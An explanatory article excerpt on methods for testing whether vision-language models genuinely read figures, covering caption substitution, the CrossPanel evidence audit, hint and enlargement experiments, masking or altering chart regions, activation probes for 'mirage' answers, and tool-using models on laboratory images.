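Replacing the image with a caption is a simpler version of the same test. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* compared eight open models on nine benchmarks. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with a short caption as with the image. Either the questions needed only the gist of the picture, or the models were poor at using the picture. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) uses more detailed descriptions, written by Qwen3.5-9B, to check whether language alone can provide the information its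 questions need. A high score in such a test shows that a system can answer without the picture once something else has described it, but a low score may only mean that the description left out the relevant detail.

### Correct answers with wrong evidence

In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model answered correctly but misread the figure. Their benchmark has 2,650 four-option questions about multi-panel scientific figures, and people reviewed every question. In 2,155 questions, the model has to find something in one place to determine where to look next.

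Suppose the wheat paper's figure had a second panel, with a line for each treatment showing soil moisture by month. A question might ask how moist the soil was in August under the treatment with the highest yield. The researchers would check four facts in the model's response:

| Fact | What the response has to get right | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which thing the question is about | It picks mineral fertiliser |
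| Condition | The circumstances and the rule for comparing | It uses July |
| Binding | Where that thing appears in the other panel | It follows another treatment's line |
| Query | The reading or calculation at that place | It reads 18% as 22% |

The last two are judged relative to the object the model chose, so a response that wrongly picks mineral fertiliser but reads that treatment's moisture correctly has an error in the object only. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each response with the figure and with reference notes that people had reviewed. It marked each fact as supported, wrong, not shown or unresolved, so omitting a fact from a short explanation doesn't count as an error.

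Across 15 models and 251 questions, between 8% and 57% of correct answers came with at least one explicit factual error. The table below shows six of the models. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share of correct answers that would be lucky guesses if a model solved some questions and guessed at random on the rest. For an accuracy $A$ with four options, that share is $(1-A)/(3A)$.

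| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with all four facts supported | Correct answers with an error | Expected lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.5% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.6% | 48.2% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 56.6% | 40.7% |

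The last two columns are within ten points of each other for 14 of the 15 models. Much of the problem may therefore come from the answer format, because a model that misreads a figure still has a fair chance of picking the right option out of four. Open-ended questions would reveal many of these misreadings without an audit.

A model can misread a value substantially and still answer a comparison question correctly, whether or not the question is multiple choice. InternVL3.5-38B correctly named the protein state that one question asked for, but it gave the change in that state's population as about −10 percentage points instead of −6.

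The audit also found differences between models that accuracy doesn't measure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got two more questions right than GPT-5.4 mini, but 34 of its correct answers contained an error, compared with 19 for GPT-5.4 mini. A single model judged the answers, and some of its decisions may be wrong.

Changing the order of the options is a check that takes less work. Qwen3.5-35B scored about 67% in each of four orders, but it changed its answer at least once on 82 of 247 questions and was right in all four orders on only 49%. Without the figures it averaged 34.5%, so it was certainly using them, but not reliably.

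### What the hints repaired

Lu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on 57 questions. One was a hint that named the correct object and conditions but not the value to be read. The other was a set of four overlapping enlargements of the figure.

| Help given to Qwen3.5-35B | Requested reading correct |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 57 |
| Enlargements | 30 of 57 |
| Hint | 42 of 57 |
| Both | 39 of 57 |

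The hint produced 13 more correct readings, an increase of 23 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 37). For this model, finding the right thing to read was often harder than reading it. But the hint also removes the first step of a two-step question, so some improvement was to be expected.

The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the enlargements. On a question about a group in a clinical trial, it found the right group with the hint alone but misread its value as about zero. With the enlargements alone, it chose the wrong group. With both, it found the group and read the value as about 0.5. Over all 57 questions, the hint increased its correct readings from 25 to 32, but scoring only the final answers would have missed this improvement because the number of correct answers stayed at 32.

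### Hiding or changing part of a figure

Auditing a response depends on what the model chooses to write. A tester can avoid this by changing the part of the figure that contains the answer and seeing whether the model's answer changes with it. For the question about the wheat yield with mineral fertiliser, four altered charts would be enough:

| Change to the chart | Answer from a model that reads the bar |
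|---|---|
| Cover the mineral fertiliser bar | It can't tell |
| Cover the compost bar | 4.2 |
| Lower the mineral fertiliser bar to 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lower the compost bar to 3.6 | 4.2 |

The second and fourth charts are controls. A model that changes its answer on those too may be reacting to any alteration. The third chart gives the strongest evidence, because a model is unlikely to answer 3.6 without reading the bar. Unlike redrawing whole charts for a benchmark, this method changes only one part at a time, which shows where the answer came from.

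An invented answer can help show whether a model read the figure. When Oamen and colleagues blurred the label "Academic Funding" in a chart, GPT-5.2 replaced it with "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. The model should have reported the label as unreadable. But the change suggests that its original answer came from the label, since it couldn't reproduce that answer once the label was blurred.

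If changing or removing a figure has little effect on a model's performance, the model may not be reading the figure. Liu, Du and colleagues found such small effects for mathematics problems in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*. They attribute this to the amount of information in the text and answer options, which guides models to the right answer.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open models with changes of several sizes. Its main experiments use POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object.

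A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, before its language model processes them. The researchers first deleted a random 75% of these tokens, which lowered accuracy by only about three points for two of the models. The remaining quarter may be enough to recognize an object such as a baseball glove, because by that stage each token can contain information from other parts of the image. When the researchers replaced the photographs with black images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, close to chance, which suggests that the models did need the photographs.

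Changes to the object itself are more revealing. These are the shares of "yes" answers for photographs that originally contained the object:

| Photograph | "Yes" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Original | 93–99% |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with a different one | 27–63% |

(The last row covers six of the seven models.)

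Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a black shape like a glove on a player's hand is still good evidence of a glove. Covering the object with a rectangle hides the outline. Replacing the object is the clearest test because the correct answer becomes "no". The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* describes making the replacements with an image-editing model and checking them by hand, which left 117 usable photographs. The models still answered "yes" for at least a quarter of them, probably because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object.

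The models' probabilities changed more steadily than their answers. On the questions where "yes" was correct, the average probability of "yes" was 93% with the original photograph, 77% with the object's pixels blacked out, 60% after replacement and 47% with a black image. A model can therefore keep the same answer while the probability it gives that answer falls. Testers who can see the probabilities can detect a dependence on the image that accuracy doesn't show.

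These results may not carry over to charts. A model can guess a hidden glove from a baseball field, but the yields of two treatments are little help in guessing the yield of a third. In a line chart, however, a model can often estimate a hidden point from its neighbours, so a tester should change the point instead of covering it.

### Explanations and internal activations

An explanation that describes the figure correctly is weak evidence that the model read it. The description could come from the caption or general knowledge, and models also write convincing descriptions of images they never received. A false description is more useful evidence because it shows that something went wrong even when the answer is right.

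When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B for an answer without an explanation, its accuracy fell from 68% to 48%. Writing the explanation evidently helped the model work out the answer, but this doesn't show that what it wrote came from the figure.

*Mirage Probes* instead used models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text and images. It gave the activations from a response made with the image to a probe, a small classifier meant to predict whether the model would have responded in much the same way without the image.

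The researchers labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer or was unsure because it couldn't see. They left out the remaining cases. To stop the probe from relying on the question's topic, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question led to different labels.

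The table gives accuracy for probes trained on these pairs from three benchmarks, where chance is 50%.

| What the classifier used | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the response | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The second row suggests that the activations contain some information that the words don't, but the advantage is only seven to nine points. The third row looks much better, and the paper recommends this kind of probe as a classifier. But its accuracy may be partly circular, because the label depends on how the model responds without the image, and the probe uses activations from that condition. The probe may have learned to recognise when the model is saying it can't see anything, which a tester could find out by reading the response.

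The labels are the bigger problem. If a model would have guessed the right answer without a chart, it can read the chart carefully and still give the same answer, which the researchers would label mirage-like. The probe therefore detects responses that resemble the model's responses without an image, but it can't establish that the model ignored the image it was given.

The paper also proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text, and in the other, it forms something like a false image internally. To measure how much the text helps, it compares the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the question $Q$ with its probability after an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$, such as "What is the answer?":

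$$\mathrm{PHI}=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset).$$

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark. The VQA-RAD questions therefore made the correct answer less likely, yet the probes worked best there. The researchers hypothesize that false images explain this, but VQA-RAD also differs from the other two benchmarks in question format and subject. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Probes need access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. None of the benchmarks consisted mainly of charts or tables.

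### Models that use tools

Many current systems can crop an image, enlarge it or measure it with code, which gives them more ways to get evidence from it. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) reports results with and without such tools on 161 open questions, written by experts, about images from biology laboratories such as gels, microscope images and cell-sorting plots. Models received only the image and the question. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, and each answered fewer than 17% of the questions correctly in all three attempts. A language model that classified the errors attributed 83–93% of them to misreading the image, depending on the model tested.

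The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Its version, *VIALS-AA* (2026), lets models run code and inspect the images, and counts a question as solved only if all three attempts are correct. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, while the comparable earlier score was below 17%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools, because the models changed too.

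A long record of measurements doesn't prove that a model read a figure correctly, any more than a long explanation does. One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, numbered 22, on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and correctly answered 40–50 kDa (kilodaltons). Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answer after measuring the positions of the reference bands and calculating that the spot was at 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 viewed 20 images and drew its own guide lines, but answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have measured the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the spot.

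More tool use didn't reliably mean better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59%. When two small models were given a visual editing tool on the 57 questions from *CrossPanel*, one got one more question right and the other got one fewer. Neither gave more answers with fully supported evidence.

### Does measuring pixels count as reading?

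Artificial Analysis also considers models that interpret images without native vision, meaning that they can't take an image as input. With code, such a model can still get information out of the image file. Suppose that in the wheat chart, zero on the axis is at pixel row 400 and 5 tonnes is at row 100. A program finds that the top of the mineral fertiliser bar is at row 148. The yield is then

$$\frac{400-148}{400-100}\times 5 = 4.2 \text{ tonnes per hectare}.$$

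The system has read the figure in the sense that its answer depends on the chart. If a tester lowers the bar to 3.6, the program's answer will change to 3.6, whereas a model working from memory would fail this test. But the model hasn't recognised the bar by looking at it, and it might fail on an unevenly lit photograph of the same chart, where the bar no longer has a single colour. The score mostly measures how well the model writes programs for analysing images.

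Whether the tool measures the image or interprets it also matters. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model trained only on text tasks answers questions about photographs by combining three functions. One finds named objects, one crops the image, and one passes a question to BLIP-VQA, a separate vision model. When BLIP-VQA supplies the answer, the system has used the image, but the language model has only chosen what question to send.

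Whether an answer obtained with tools counts as reading the figure depends on the benchmark's purpose. A laboratory that wants correct readings can accept any of these methods. A researcher comparing the vision of two models should switch the tools off, or allow only cropping and enlargement, because the model must still interpret the image itself. Both should report which tools were available and whether they included another vision model.

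When a model uses tools to crop or otherwise process a figure, testers can also alter the resulting image. *FaithEyes* (2026) adds a second model that judges whether each processed image helps to answer the question. A helpful crop may still have no effect on the answer, so a tester could replace it with one in which the bar has a different height. If the model still answers 4.2, it didn't get the answer from the crop, although it may have read it from the original chart. Changing the bar in both images would show whether it did.
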